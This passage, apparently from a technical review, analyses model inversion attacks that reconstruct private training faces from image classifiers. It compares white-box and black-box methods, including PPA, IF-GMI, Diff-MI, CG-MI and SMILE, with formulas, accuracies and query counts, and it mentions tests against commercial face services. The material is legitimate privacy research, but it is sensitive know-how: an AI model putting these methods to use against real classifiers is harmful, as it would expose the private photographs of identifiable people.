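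Top-5 accuracy only partly supports this. With MetFaces, 27% of the reconstructions for the FaceScrub ResNet-152 failed, but in 70% of those failures the right person was among the evaluation classifier's five highest-scoring identities. For CelebA, 60% failed, and the right person was in the top five in only 41% of those cases, so most of the CelebA failures were not just confusions between a few similar people.

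The accuracy loss measured on FaceScrub may also be too low, because Struppek and colleagues ran the search for 70 steps with the MetFaces paintings but only 50 with FFHQ, which favored MetFaces. For CelebA they used 70 steps with both.

### A large mismatch with high accuracy

The dog breed experiments seem to show that a large prior gap does not always reduce accuracy. PPA reached 91.9% to 95.0% accuracy against three classifiers trained on Stanford Dogs, a set of 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds. These photographs vary widely, and many include people, several dogs or large areas of background. The generator was trained on the 4,739 dog images in the Animal Faces-HQ (AFHQ) training set, which are uniform frontal portraits.

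However, Struppek and colleagues tried only one public dataset, so they couldn't compare the 92% to 95% with the result for a generator trained on other Stanford Dogs pictures. Their test therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost.

The generator had also learned from pictures of some of the target classes, because AFHQ and Stanford Dogs share some breeds. The face experiments exclude this advantage, which a face generator would have if its public images included photographs of the people under attack. Stanford Dogs also has far fewer classes than either face dataset, and the attacker needs only a typical member of a breed, not a particular dog.

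The scoring reduced the mismatch further. The target classifiers were trained on whole scenes, but Struppek and colleagues trained the evaluation classifier on cropped images of dogs because they expected a classifier trained on whole scenes to have trouble with AFHQ-style portraits. The evaluation classifier recognized only 80% of held-out dogs in cropped photographs, a lower rate than it achieved on the reconstructions. The attack's clean portraits were apparently easier to classify than real photographs.

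The result may also be hard to reproduce. Ho and colleagues ran PPA with the same datasets and the same type of network, a ResNeSt-101, and measured 82.0% accuracy instead of 91.9%.

### What the loss consists of

Cropping and resizing can remove differences in framing, as the PubFig83 results show, but they can't supply missing identity features. If no latent vector produces a face with the target's features, the search returns whichever available face the classifier scores highest, and that face may share only a beard or a hairstyle with the target. This probably accounts for some of the MetFaces failures, since the attack worked for some people and failed for others. Average accuracy doesn't show this pattern, because a score of 73% could mean that the attack is moderately reliable for everyone, or that it nearly always works for three-quarters of the people and almost never for the rest.

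The MetFaces results can't show how much of the loss comes from missing features, because the medium and the number of images change along with the range of faces. The generator may also produce worse images after training on only 1,336 examples.

Generator quality alone could account for a loss of this size. In the component tests described earlier, using the weaker BigGAN lowered PPA's accuracy by 36 points with the same public data. Switching from FFHQ to MetFaces lowered accuracy by 19 points against the same classifier. The BigGAN result doesn't show that the MetFaces generator is weak, but the loss can't be attributed to the paintings without controlling for generator quality.

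Struppek and colleagues also measured coverage, roughly the share of a person's private photographs that have a similar reconstruction. Switching to MetFaces lowered coverage from 0.28 to 0.08 for the CelebA ResNet-152 and from 0.10 to 0.07 for the FaceScrub one, which fits the larger loss of accuracy on CelebA. But the network that compares the images was trained on ImageNet, a general image collection, and may be sensitive to painted skin and brushwork as well as face shape. Low coverage could therefore reflect the style of the images, a lack of suitable faces, or both.

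Another part of the loss comes from the search, as Nguyen and colleagues' tests of LOMMA with KED-MI's generators show for IR-152:

| Search | Public CelebA | Public FFHQ | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI with cross-entropy | 80.5% | 52.9% | 27.7 |
| With surrogate networks | 84.7% | 64.1% | 20.6 |
| With logit maximization | 92.5% | 67.7% | 24.7 |
| With both (LOMMA) | 92.9% | 77.3% | 15.7 |

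With FFHQ as public data, the full LOMMA search came within about 3 points of ordinary KED-MI with CelebA. A better search can therefore recover much of the accuracy KED-MI loses with FFHQ, even if the attacker can't improve the generator.

The surrogate networks helped much more when there was a prior gap. Adding them to logit maximization raised accuracy by 0.5 points with CelebA and 9.5 points with FFHQ. The pattern was the same for VGG16 (1.2 and 7.6 points) and face.evoLve (0.7 and 3.5 points). One explanation is that reconstructions are more likely to exploit quirks of the target classifier when the generator can't easily produce the right face. The attacks with CelebA also had less room to improve, since logit maximization alone reached about 90% accuracy.

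The PLG-MI paper similarly found that its max-margin loss improved on cross-entropy more when the public data was FaceScrub than when it was FFHQ. A weak search may therefore make a difficult prior look worse than it is.

Some of the loss may also come from the scoring, since Ho and colleagues found that evaluation classifiers trained on CelebA rejected more good likenesses when the generator was trained on FFHQ.

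### Why the two losses can't be subtracted

With CelebA as private data, KED-MI's accuracy fell 27 points against the 64-pixel IR-152, and PPA's fell 41 points against the 224-pixel ResNet-152. The 14-point difference does not isolate the effect of resolution, because the two experiments changed the public data differently. The low-resolution experiment replaced CelebA with FFHQ as public data, while the high-resolution experiment replaced FFHQ with MetFaces. PPA's starting accuracy of 80.6% therefore already includes any loss from using FFHQ instead of CelebA.

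When the public data changes, KED-MI trains a new generator using the target classifier, while PPA swaps one downloaded generator for another. The two experiments also use different target networks, evaluation classifiers and crops.

Even losses from the same change of public data would be hard to compare in percentage points, because an attack near 100% has little room to show a difference. One alternative is to compare the odds of success. If $a$ is the accuracy with the closer public data and $b$ the accuracy with the more distant data, the odds fall by a factor of

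$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

Measuring the loss in odds instead of points changes the order of the low-resolution results. PLG-MI had the smallest loss in points, but its odds of success fell by a factor of 9.9, compared with 3.5 for KED-MI and 2.7 for LOMMA against IR-152. At high resolution, the factor for ResNet-152 is 4.7 on FaceScrub and 6.3 on CelebA. These factors differ much less than the corresponding losses of 20 and 41 points. The number of successful reconstructions may matter most to an attacker, but a conclusion about resolution should hold on both scales, since neither is the correct one.

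To measure how resolution changes the cost of moving from CelebA to FFHQ, researchers need four accuracies from the same attack:

$$\Delta = \big[A_{224}(\text{CelebA}) - A_{224}(\text{FFHQ})\big] - \big[A_{64}(\text{CelebA}) - A_{64}(\text{FFHQ})\big]$$

Here $A_{224}(\text{CelebA})$ is the accuracy at 224 pixels with public images from CelebA, and the other three terms are defined the same way. A positive $\Delta$ would mean that the gap reduces accuracy more at high resolution. Struppek and colleagues didn't attack their CelebA classifiers with a generator trained on other CelebA images, so their experiments lack the first of the four values.

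More recent work doesn't necessarily include that baseline. *From Head to Tail* (2025) proposes a black-box attack on high-resolution classifiers, using generators trained on CelebA and FFHQ. To keep the attacks practical, it uses public and private images from different distributions in every experiment, so there is no same-distribution result from which to calculate the accuracy loss.

### A controlled experiment

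A controlled experiment would add several priors to the resolution test outlined earlier, using one private dataset and one type of network at 64 and 224 pixels. Each prior would differ from another in one main respect:

| Public images | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Other people from the private dataset | The baseline, with almost no gap |
| The same number of FFHQ images, cropped to match | The effect of using a different photograph collection |
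| The same FFHQ images without the crop | The effect of framing |
| 1,336 of the cropped FFHQ images | The effect of having few images |
| Those 1,336 images converted to a painted style | The effect of the medium |
| MetFaces, cropped to match | The remaining effect, including its narrower range of faces |

The researchers would train the same type of generator on each set and check how well it reproduces the variety and quality of its training images. Otherwise, they could again mistake a weak generator for a large prior gap. They would also need to give every search the same number of starting faces and the same number of final images.

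A further check could separate missing faces from failed searches. Unlike an attacker, the researchers have the private photographs, so they can look for the closest face the generator is able to produce:

$$r_c = \min_z \; d\big(\tau(G(z)),\, x_c\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $\tau$ is a fixed crop followed by resizing, $x_c$ is a private photograph of person $c$, and $d$ measures the difference between two faces using a recognition network not used in the attack. A large $r_c$ would suggest that the generator can't produce that person's features. If $r_c$ is small but the attack still fails, either the search missed a suitable face or the classifier didn't provide enough information to find it. This minimization can also get stuck, so it would need many starting points.

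The experiment would have to be fairly large. Nguyen and colleagues give error margins of 3.9 points for KED-MI with CelebA and 5.0 with FFHQ against IR-152. If the margins were the same at 224 pixels and the errors were independent, the margin for $\Delta$ would be

$$\sqrt{2\,(3.9^2 + 5.0^2)} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

An effect of resolution smaller than that could easily be noise. Attacking more people and training each classifier several times would reduce the margin.

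The attacks themselves would take a manageable amount of computing time. At PPA's speed of about five minutes per person, testing 100 people with six priors, two image sizes and three trained copies of each classifier would take about 300 hours on one graphics card. Training the twelve generators would add to that, and could well take longer than the attacks.

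## Adapting the image prior to the private data

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 try to recover some of the accuracy that attacks lose when a fixed generator can't easily produce the target's features. AlignMI keeps the generator fixed but cleans up the gradients that guide the search. PPDG-MI retrains the generator on the attack's own results, IF-GMI adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as its input, and Diff-MI replaces the GAN with a diffusion model adapted to the target classifier.

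### How much of the gradient the generator can use

When an attack uses a generator, only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies in the span of the columns of the generator's Jacobian $J$ affects the search. This span is the tangent space, a flat approximation to the surface of images the generator can produce.

In their 2025 paper on the manifold hypothesis, Peng and colleagues measure the usable part with an alignment score, the cosine mentioned earlier. The product $JJ^\top$ from the earlier derivation isn't suitable for this, because it stretches some directions more than others. They therefore find perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and compute

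$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{\lVert UU^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the gradient lies entirely along the surface, and a score of 0 means the gradient is perpendicular to it. In a PPA attack on a 224-pixel ResNet-18, the scores stayed just above a random vector's score of about 0.06 throughout the search, even as the classifier became more confident.

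Peng and colleagues suspected that classifiers leak more when their gradients lie more closely along the surface of natural images. To test this, they fine-tuned a 64-pixel classifier of 100 people from CelebA with an added reward for this alignment, estimating the surface with part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8% as the alignment measured on training images increased from 0.18 to 0.34, then fell to 69.7% at 0.41.

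A rise of three points is weak support because it comes from a single attack on each classifier. The true effect could be larger, because the classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs fell from 96.5% to 93.8% as attack accuracy rose, and less accurate classifiers are usually harder to attack. Torp and colleagues offer an alternative to alignment as the explanation of leakage. They attribute privacy to a classifier's reliance on non-robust features, which small changes to an image can destroy.

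### Averaging gradients with AlignMI

An attacker can't retrain the target classifier to improve its gradients. AlignMI instead makes $K$ slightly different versions $x_1, \dots, x_K$ of the current image and averages their gradients:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_k), \qquad z \leftarrow z - \eta\, J^\top \tilde{g}$$

Averaging over versions of the image partly cancels the noise that differs between them and keeps what they share. One variant, perturbation-averaged alignment (PAA), adds random noise to the pixels. The other, transformation-averaged alignment (TAA), crops, flips and slightly rotates the image. Both used 50 versions per step in the main tests, which attacked 224-pixel classifiers with a generator trained on FFHQ.

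| Private data | Target classifier | PPA | PPA with PAA | PPA with TAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 86.1% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | 81.9% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| CelebA | ResNeSt-50 | 71.1% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-18 | 81.5% | 83.8% | 93.8% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| FaceScrub | ResNeSt-50 | 71.4% | 73.0% | 84.1% |

TAA gained 5 to 13 percentage points, and PAA gained 2 to 5. Peng and colleagues think PAA does worse because classifiers are rarely trained on noisy images, so the noise itself lowers their confidence.

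Both variants raised the alignment score, but a higher score can't by itself explain the gains. Every column of $J$ lies in the tangent space, so for any gradient $g$

$$J^\top (g - UU^\top g) = 0$$

The part that points off the surface does not affect the latent vector. If averaging removed only that part, the alignment score would rise but the search would take the same steps. Averaging must therefore also improve the part along the surface, which can contain noise too.

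TAA resembles the random cropping in PPA, but PPA crops the image once per step, while TAA averages over 50 random versions, so the search favors faces that score well under many small changes. PPA's final selection step favors the same stability, and it added 13.5 points in the component tests described earlier. Peng and colleagues left this step out, so TAA might add less to the complete attack. TAA also took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as PPA, and Peng and colleagues did not give ordinary PPA the extra time.

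AlignMI makes attacks stronger in general, but it may do little about the prior gap. Peng and colleagues added TAA to LOMMA at 64 pixels, using a StyleGAN and a CelebA classifier labeled FaceNet. Accuracy rose from 93.7% to 96.7% with public images from CelebA, and from 74.0% to 84.9% with FFHQ. Switching to FFHQ therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points with TAA, compared with 20 without it, but it reduced the odds of success by about the same factor (5.3 with TAA and 5.2 without). With KED-MI's smaller generator, TAA raised or lowered accuracy by less than one point.

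### Retraining the generator on its own results

Peng and colleagues introduced pseudo-private data guided model inversion (PPDG-MI) in 2024. The best reconstructions from a first attack should resemble the private photographs more than ordinary generated faces do, so an attacker can use them as a substitute for private data and make the generator produce similar faces more often.

The attacker first runs PPA on one person and keeps the five or ten reconstructions whose scores hold up best under random transformations. For each of these, $\hat{x}$, the attacker looks for a similar face that the generator produces easily:

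$$z_p = \arg\min_z \; d\big(\hat{x}, G_\theta(z)\big) - \lambda D\big(G_\theta(z)\big)$$

Here $d$ is LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a network's internal features, $D$ is the discriminator's score, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. The attacker then keeps $z_p$ fixed and adjusts the generator to bring that face closer to the reconstruction:

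$$\min_\theta \; d\big(\hat{x}, G_\theta(z_p)\big)$$

Finally, the attacker repeats the search with the new generator and restores the original one before moving on to the next person. The most accurate version, PPDG-MMD, compares whole groups of faces using the maximum mean discrepancy instead of matching them one by one.

Unlike in GMI, the discriminator here identifies faces that the generator produces often and does not penalize the final reconstruction. Leaving it out lowered attack accuracy by about 13% to 22%.

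These are the results at 224 pixels with a generator trained on FFHQ:

| Private data | Target classifier | PPA | PPDG-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| CelebA | ResNeSt-50 | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| FaceScrub | ResNeSt-50 | 73.7% | 78.4% |

PPDG-MMD gained 4 to 8 points. Both attacks took 70 search steps in total, but tuning the generator roughly doubled the running time. As in the AlignMI tests, PPA ran without its final selection. AlignMI's gains with TAA were larger on average, even though it did not change the generator, so a better search may help as much as a better prior. The two papers used separately trained classifiers and different settings, so this comparison is rough.

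The tuning has to be gentle. When Peng and colleagues simply made the generator match 10,000 reconstructions of 100 people, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 17.6%. That test also combined many people, so the matching method may not be the only cause of the drop.

Tuning the generator's finest layers made little difference. Tuning only the layers up to 128 pixels came within one to four points of tuning all layers up to 1024 pixels. This fits the earlier calculation that a 224-pixel classifier has almost no influence on the finest details.

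PPDG-MI can't add information that the first attack failed to extract. If the first reconstructions show the wrong face, tuning the generator on them makes it more likely to produce that face. In one 64-pixel test with FFHQ as public data, PPDG-MI lowered the accuracy of KED-MI with LOMMA's loss from 71.8% to 60.5%. Peng and colleagues blame the drop on poor first-round images, whose faults build up as the generator learns from them.

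The method's name and motivation suggest that it narrows the gap between the public and private priors. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues mixed private photographs into the public data, and accuracy rose with the share of private images. But the mixture included photographs of the target people, so the attacker gained much more than photographs in a similar style.

Direct evidence that adapting the prior narrows the gap is mixed. Against a 64-pixel VGG16, PPDG-MI raised the accuracy of GMI with LOMMA's loss from 64.5% to 76.9% with CelebA as public data, and from 38.2% to 50.8% with FFHQ, so the gap between the two public datasets stayed at about 26 points. Against face.evoLVe, the gap shrank from 29 points to 24. Peng and colleagues did not test PPDG-MI or AlignMI with MetFaces, the public dataset with which a fixed generator performs worst.

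### Searching inside the generator

*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* did run that test on its method, intermediate features enhanced generative model inversion (IF-GMI). IF-GMI treats StyleGAN2's synthesis network as a chain of blocks, $G_1$ to $G_{L+1}$. Each block passes a grid of numbers, its features, to the next. Early blocks mostly control pose and face shape, and later ones control smaller details.

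The attacker starts with a search over the latent vector $w$, much as in PPA, and runs the best result through the first block. The next search adjusts that block's output $f_1$ together with $w$. The attacker then passes the improved features through the second block and repeats the process. At stage $i$, the search solves

$$\min_{f_i,\, w} \; \mathcal{L}_P\big(T(G_{L+1} \circ \cdots \circ G_{i+1}(f_i, w)),\, c\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert f_i - f_i^0 \rVert_1 \le r_i$$

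where $f_i^0$ is the starting value of the features and $r_i$ limits the sum of their absolute changes. A similar limit applies to $w$. The loss is PPA's Poincaré loss.

Searching over the generator's intermediate features, rather than only $w$, gives the attack much more freedom. In the standard 1024-pixel StyleGAN2, a single 8 by 8 grid of features contains 32,768 numbers, compared with 512 in $w$. The grid can therefore represent faces that no value of $w$ would produce, which should help most when the public images lack the right visual features.

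| Private data | Target classifier | Public data | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-18 | FFHQ | 96.2% | 97.9% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-18 | MetFaces | 62.8% | 94.9% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | MetFaces | 73.1% | 90.4% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-169 | MetFaces | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | FFHQ | 80.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | MetFaces | 39.6% | 78.4% |

On CelebA, IF-GMI lost 13 points when the prior was switched from FFHQ to MetFaces, compared with 41 for PPA. The odds fell by a factor of 2.9 for IF-GMI and 6.3 for PPA. Of these methods, only IF-GMI has results suggesting that it greatly narrows a large prior gap in both points and odds.

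IF-GMI did worse in later tests. Ho and colleagues measured 72.5% for IF-GMI with MetFaces against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, compared with the earlier 94.9%. In MIBench, IF-GMI scored 81.5% at 224 pixels with FFHQ, below PPA's 91.3%. Several of the PPA figures above are also identical to those Struppek and colleagues published in 2022. If *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* copied them, IF-GMI and PPA may have been tested against separately trained classifiers.

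The choice of how many blocks to search also gave IF-GMI an advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have. For each pair of public and private datasets, the paper compared attack accuracy on ten people using different numbers of blocks. Measuring that accuracy requires an evaluation classifier trained on the private data. In the paper's example, with FFHQ and CelebA, three sets of intermediate features worked best.

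The limits $r_i$ are meant to keep the images realistic, but they had almost no effect in the published test. On 100 people from CelebA with FFHQ as public data, accuracy was 94.7% with the limits and 94.5% without them. Searching only $w$ gave 80.3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the intermediate features. The limits might matter more with MetFaces as public data, because the search has to move further from the public images.

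### Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

Diff-MI, from *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, trains a new generator for each target classifier. The attacker selects and labels public images as in PLG-MI, and a diffusion model then learns to generate images for each label.

Next, the attacker generates images with the diffusion model, scores them with the target classifier, and adjusts the diffusion model to raise those scores. Adjusting the whole model this way produces meaningless images, so Diff-MI adjusts only five layers in the middle of the network and the part that processes the class label.

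The last stage is a search over the image itself. For an image $x$ and class $c$, the attacker minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\Big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}(T(x), c), \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The attacker adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image, and the diffusion model $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts that noise. Its predictions are accurate for images like those it was trained on, so the first term is small when $x$ looks like a plausible member of the class. $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets the amount of noise, which decreases during the search. The second term uses the target classifier to extend PLG-MI's max-margin loss to several of the closest competing identities instead of one, and it keeps the classifier's internal features for $x$ close to those for the selected public images.

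A GAN limits the search to images it can generate. Diff-MI only penalizes implausible images, so its search can produce a less plausible image if a higher classifier score outweighs the penalty.

In the 224-pixel comparison with FFHQ described earlier, Diff-MI reached 91.4% accuracy and PPA 77.3%. Diff-MI also had a better FID, at 57.5 compared with 64.1. Despite the 14-point difference in accuracy, its feature distance under the evaluation classifier was only slightly lower, at 133.5 compared with 135.9. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of diffusion from that of training a generator for the target, and it doesn't include MetFaces.

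In the 64-pixel results, Diff-MI lost 15.4 points against VGG16, 2.7 against IR-152 and 2.3 against face.evoLVe when the public data changed from CelebA to FFHQ. PLG-MI, which uses similar labels with a GAN, lost 10.4, 3.0 and 6.5 points against the same three models. Using a diffusion model therefore doesn't consistently make the attack less sensitive to the public data.

Better public images can make more difference than a new type of prior. The same experiments used a cleaned and aligned version of FaceScrub as public data. Against a VGG16 trained on CelebA, PLG-MI reached 83% with these images, up from 55% in the original PLG-MI paper, and KED-MI reached 39%, up from 5%. The two papers' FFHQ results for these attacks agree to within about two points, so the cleaning and alignment probably caused the improvement. The cleaned version shows almost as many people as the original (526 instead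 of 530), so having too few people is unlikely to be the main reason FaceScrub did so badly in the earlier tests.

### When more freedom produces misleading faces

Widening the search can only improve the best score it could reach. If $S$ is the set of images available to the original attack and $S'$ is a larger set that contains it, then

$$\min_{x \in S'} \mathcal{L}(T(x), c) \;\le\; \min_{x \in S} \mathcal{L}(T(x), c)$$

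No similar claim holds for likeness to the target. The new images might include a better portrait of that person, or just a pattern that the classifier wrongly labels as the target.

A wider search also filters out less noise. If all 32,768 numbers in an 8 by 8 grid of features could change the image independently, the share of a random gradient that survives at 224 pixels would rise from about 0.06 to

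$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}768}{150{,}528}} \approx 0.47$$

The layers after that grid still bias the output toward realistic faces, but the search can move in many more directions, including ones that a fixed $w$-space search would miss.

When Peng and colleagues repeated PPDG-MI's tuning at high resolution, attack accuracy kept rising, but the images of some people became visibly worse. These images still scored well on the standard measures. One round of tuning caused few such failures, so an attacker could avoid most of them by stopping early, but could not tell from attack accuracy when to stop.

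The same problem appears in Diff-MI's own user study, at 64 pixels with public and private images from CelebA. Adapting the diffusion model to the classifier raised attack accuracy from 75.9% to 93.5%. But Mechanical Turk workers who compared images from the two versions chose the adapted one as more realistic only 33% of the time, and as more similar to the target 47%. The study shows that accuracy can rise by 18 points with no visible gain in likeness. It doesn't prove that the adapted version recovered less, because realism probably influenced the workers' judgments of similarity.

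The FaceNet distances suggest that IF-GMI only partly makes up for the lack of photographs in MetFaces, even when its attack accuracy is close to that of PPA with FFHQ. Against the ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, IF-GMI with MetFaces reached 94.9% accuracy and PPA with FFHQ reached 96.2%, but IF-GMI's images were further from the private photographs, at 0.84 compared with 0.71. On CelebA, the distances were 0.84 and 0.74, again at similar accuracy. The painted style may account for some of the difference in distance.

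The extra freedom produces some false successes, but it probably also made the reconstructions more like the targets on average. FaceNet distances fell, and none of these attacks uses FaceNet. With MetFaces as public data, IF-GMI's distances were 0.08 to 0.23 lower than PPA's. With FFHQ, TAA reduced the distance by 0.03 to 0.11, and PPDG-MMD reduced it by 0.03 to 0.06.

### Newer image generators

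Attacks on face classifiers have been slow to adopt newer generators. In the high-resolution evaluations of October and November 2026, Smith and colleagues used PPA and IF-GMI, and Zhang and colleagues used PPA and PPDG-MI. All three attacks use StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020.

*DiffMI* (2025), which is unrelated to Diff-MI, uses a ready-made diffusion model. Its attack needs no training for a particular target and performs nearly as well as attacks that require such training. But it works from leaked embeddings, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well attacks on classifiers work.

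No white-box attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a text-to-image model as its prior against a high-resolution face classifier. Such a model could cover a much wider range of faces, lighting and framing than FFHQ, and might greatly reduce the prior gap. Testing this on CelebA or FaceScrub would be difficult because text-to-image models are trained on huge collections of web images, which probably include many photographs of the same celebrities. A good likeness could then come from the generator's training data, with the classifier doing little more than selecting the face. To rule this out, researchers would need private photographs of people absent from the generator's training data, or a control attack on a classifier that was not trained on the targets.

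## Attacks that see only the classifier's outputs

An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs has to search without direct access to a gradient. With access to the weights, PPA computes the derivatives for all 512 latent numbers in one backward pass. Estimating them numerically takes two queries per number, which is 1,024 queries per step. The usual 50 steps for a single face would therefore take 51,200 queries.

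Higher resolution makes the search harder for attacks like VMI, which search a separate latent vector for each layer. A 1024-pixel StyleGAN2 takes 18 of these vectors, or 9,216 numbers. An and colleagues also report that the latent space of an ordinary GAN becomes too sparse at higher resolutions, which leaves the search with too few constraints.

A prior gap makes it harder to find a starting face. A gradient can point towards the target person even when that person's score is tiny, but an attacker without one depends on generated faces that already score fairly well. *From Head to Tail* counted such faces for a 224-pixel ResNet-50 trained on 8,631 people from VGGFace2, a large face dataset. If each person were equally likely to be the top prediction, 20,000 generated faces would miss only about

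$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{8631}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 10\%$$

of the people. In fact they missed 66% with a generator trained on CelebA and 54% with one trained on FFHQ. Doubling the number of faces barely helped, and neither did a better generator trained on the same images.

### Evolving a latent vector

The black-box version of MIRROR (2022) replaces gradient steps with a genetic algorithm. The attacker starts from the generated faces that the classifier scores highest for the target identity and picks pairs of parents, favoring those with higher scores. A child takes each entry of its latent vector $w$ from one parent or the other, with small random changes. MIRROR then clips the child's vector as in the white-box version, and carries the best face of each generation into the next unchanged.

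An and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, after uploading photographs of eight people to each. The services assigned every reconstruction to the intended person, and a second model did the same for more than half. The Azure attack took only about 2,000 queries. With eight people, however, a random face has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being assigned to the intended person, so the test is weak evidence about a service with thousands of enrolled faces.

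CG-MI, the 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues, keeps PPA's loss and final selection but searches with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. In each round the attacker draws 25 latent vectors from

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C)$$

and scores the resulting faces. The mean $m$ then moves towards the best of them, the covariance matrix $C$ stretches in directions that have worked, and $\sigma$ adjusts the step size.

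Unlike PPA and MIRROR, CG-MI searches over $z$, so every candidate passes through StyleGAN2's mapping network and stays within the usual range of faces. Without the mapping network, accuracy on CelebA fell from 77.9% to 0.03%, no better than guessing among 1,000 people. According to the paper, that version also had to search over 7,168 numbers ($14 \times 512$), so the size of the search may have contributed to the drop.

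Liu and colleagues compared four attacks on 224-pixel ResNet-18 classifiers, using FFHQ as public data. RLBMI, from *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023), uses the target's scores as rewards for a learned search. BREPMI is a label-only attack described below.

| Attack | Access | Private CelebA | Private FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | White-box | 88.3% | 98.3% |
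| CG-MI | Scores | 77.9% | 90.9% |
| RLBMI | Scores | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| BREPMI | Labels | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Losing the gradient lowered results by 7 to 10 percentage points in these experiments. CG-MI outperforms the older attacks largely because it uses StyleGAN2. With a small generator like the ones they use, it reached only 32.8% on CelebA.

CG-MI may also need more than a typical service provides. Its Poincaré loss, as the paper defines it, uses logits, which can't be fully recovered from softmax scores. The max-margin loss needs only the differences between logits, which can be computed from the scores as $o_c - o_j = \log y_c - \log y_j$. CG-MI reached 71.5% on CelebA with that loss.

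With MetFaces as public data, CG-MI's accuracy fell by 32 points to 59.2% on FaceScrub and by 53 points to 24.4% on CelebA. In *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, the same change lowered PPA's accuracy by 33 points against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, so the lack of gradients doesn't seem to have made the drop larger. CG-MI's loss on CelebA is larger than the 41 points PPA lost in 2022, but that PPA test used a ResNet-152.

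### Practicing on a local copy

SMILE, the 2025 attack from *From Head to Tail*, moves most of the search to a local surrogate:

1. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target and records the scores.
2. The attacker takes a face recognition network already trained on other people and retrains only its final layers, in three parallel copies, to reproduce those scores.
3. White-box MIRROR attacks the surrogate.
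4. A gradient-free optimizer refines the result with 1,000 more queries to the real target.

Since the 2,500 faces cover so few people, training gives more weight to those who rarely appear. A face whose top prediction is person $c$ has weight

$$\omega_c = \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,n_c + 1}}$$

where $n_c$ counts how often $c$ is among the ten highest-scoring people for any queried face. The weight is 0.53 for someone who appears once and approaches 0.1 for someone who appears often.

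The surrogate is still a poor copy of the target, but it only has to supply a starting point. For the VGGFace2 ResNet-50, one surrogate trained with FFHQ faces recognized 20% of the private test photographs, up from 7% with plain training. Querying the target with 2,500 private photographs instead of public ones gave a surrogate that recognized only 8%. The paper suggests that the target's less confident scores on public faces help more when there are so few examples.

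The results below are for 224-pixel targets and the same type of surrogate throughout. VGGFace is an older dataset of 2,622 people.

| Private data | Target classifier | Public data | PPA (white-box) | MIRROR (scores) | RLBMI (scores) | SMILE (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | ResNet-50 | CelebA | 100% | 24% | 43% | 44% |
| VGGFace2 | ResNet-50 | FFHQ | 98% | 45% | 63% | 69% |
| VGGFace | VGG16 | CelebA | 98% | 59% | 71% | 71% |
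| VGGFace | VGG16 | FFHQ | 100% | 59% | 67% | 81% |
| VGGFace | VGG16 with batch normalization | CelebA | 100% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| VGGFace | VGG16 with batch normalization | FFHQ | 98% | 61% | 61% | 64% |

SMILE falls 19 to 56 points short of PPA, a much larger gap than CG-MI shows in its own tests. SMILE's small query budget and the larger number of people may both contribute. The comparison with RLBMI is less certain because each test covered only 49 people, so one person changes the accuracy by two points, and because some of RLBMI's high-scoring images were badly distorted.

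FFHQ usually worked better than CelebA for the score-based attacks. The paper attributes this to FFHQ's greater variety, which lets generated faces resemble more of the private people.

SMILE also needs a suitable face recognition network to start from. For the VGGFace targets, that network was trained on VGGFace2, which has a similar distribution to VGGFace. With networks trained on CASIA, a different face dataset, attack accuracy against VGG16 was still 66% to 69% with CelebA and 79% to 81% with FFHQ.

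### Working from labels alone

Kahla and colleagues introduced the first label-only attack, boundary-repelling model inversion (BREPMI), in 2022. It assumes that faces far from a class's decision boundary are the most typical of that class. The attacker generates random faces until the classifier assigns one to the target person, then tests 32 points on a sphere of radius $R$ around its latent vector $z$ and moves $z$ in the direction

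$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n$$

Here $N = 32$, the $u_n$ are random unit vectors, and $\Phi$ is 0 for a point that the classifier assigns to the target and $-1$ for any other. The search therefore moves away from points that are not assigned to the target. Once the classifier assigns all 32 points to the target, the attacker enlarges the sphere by 30% and continues. Kahla and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, the search direction approaches the true gradient as $R$ grows.

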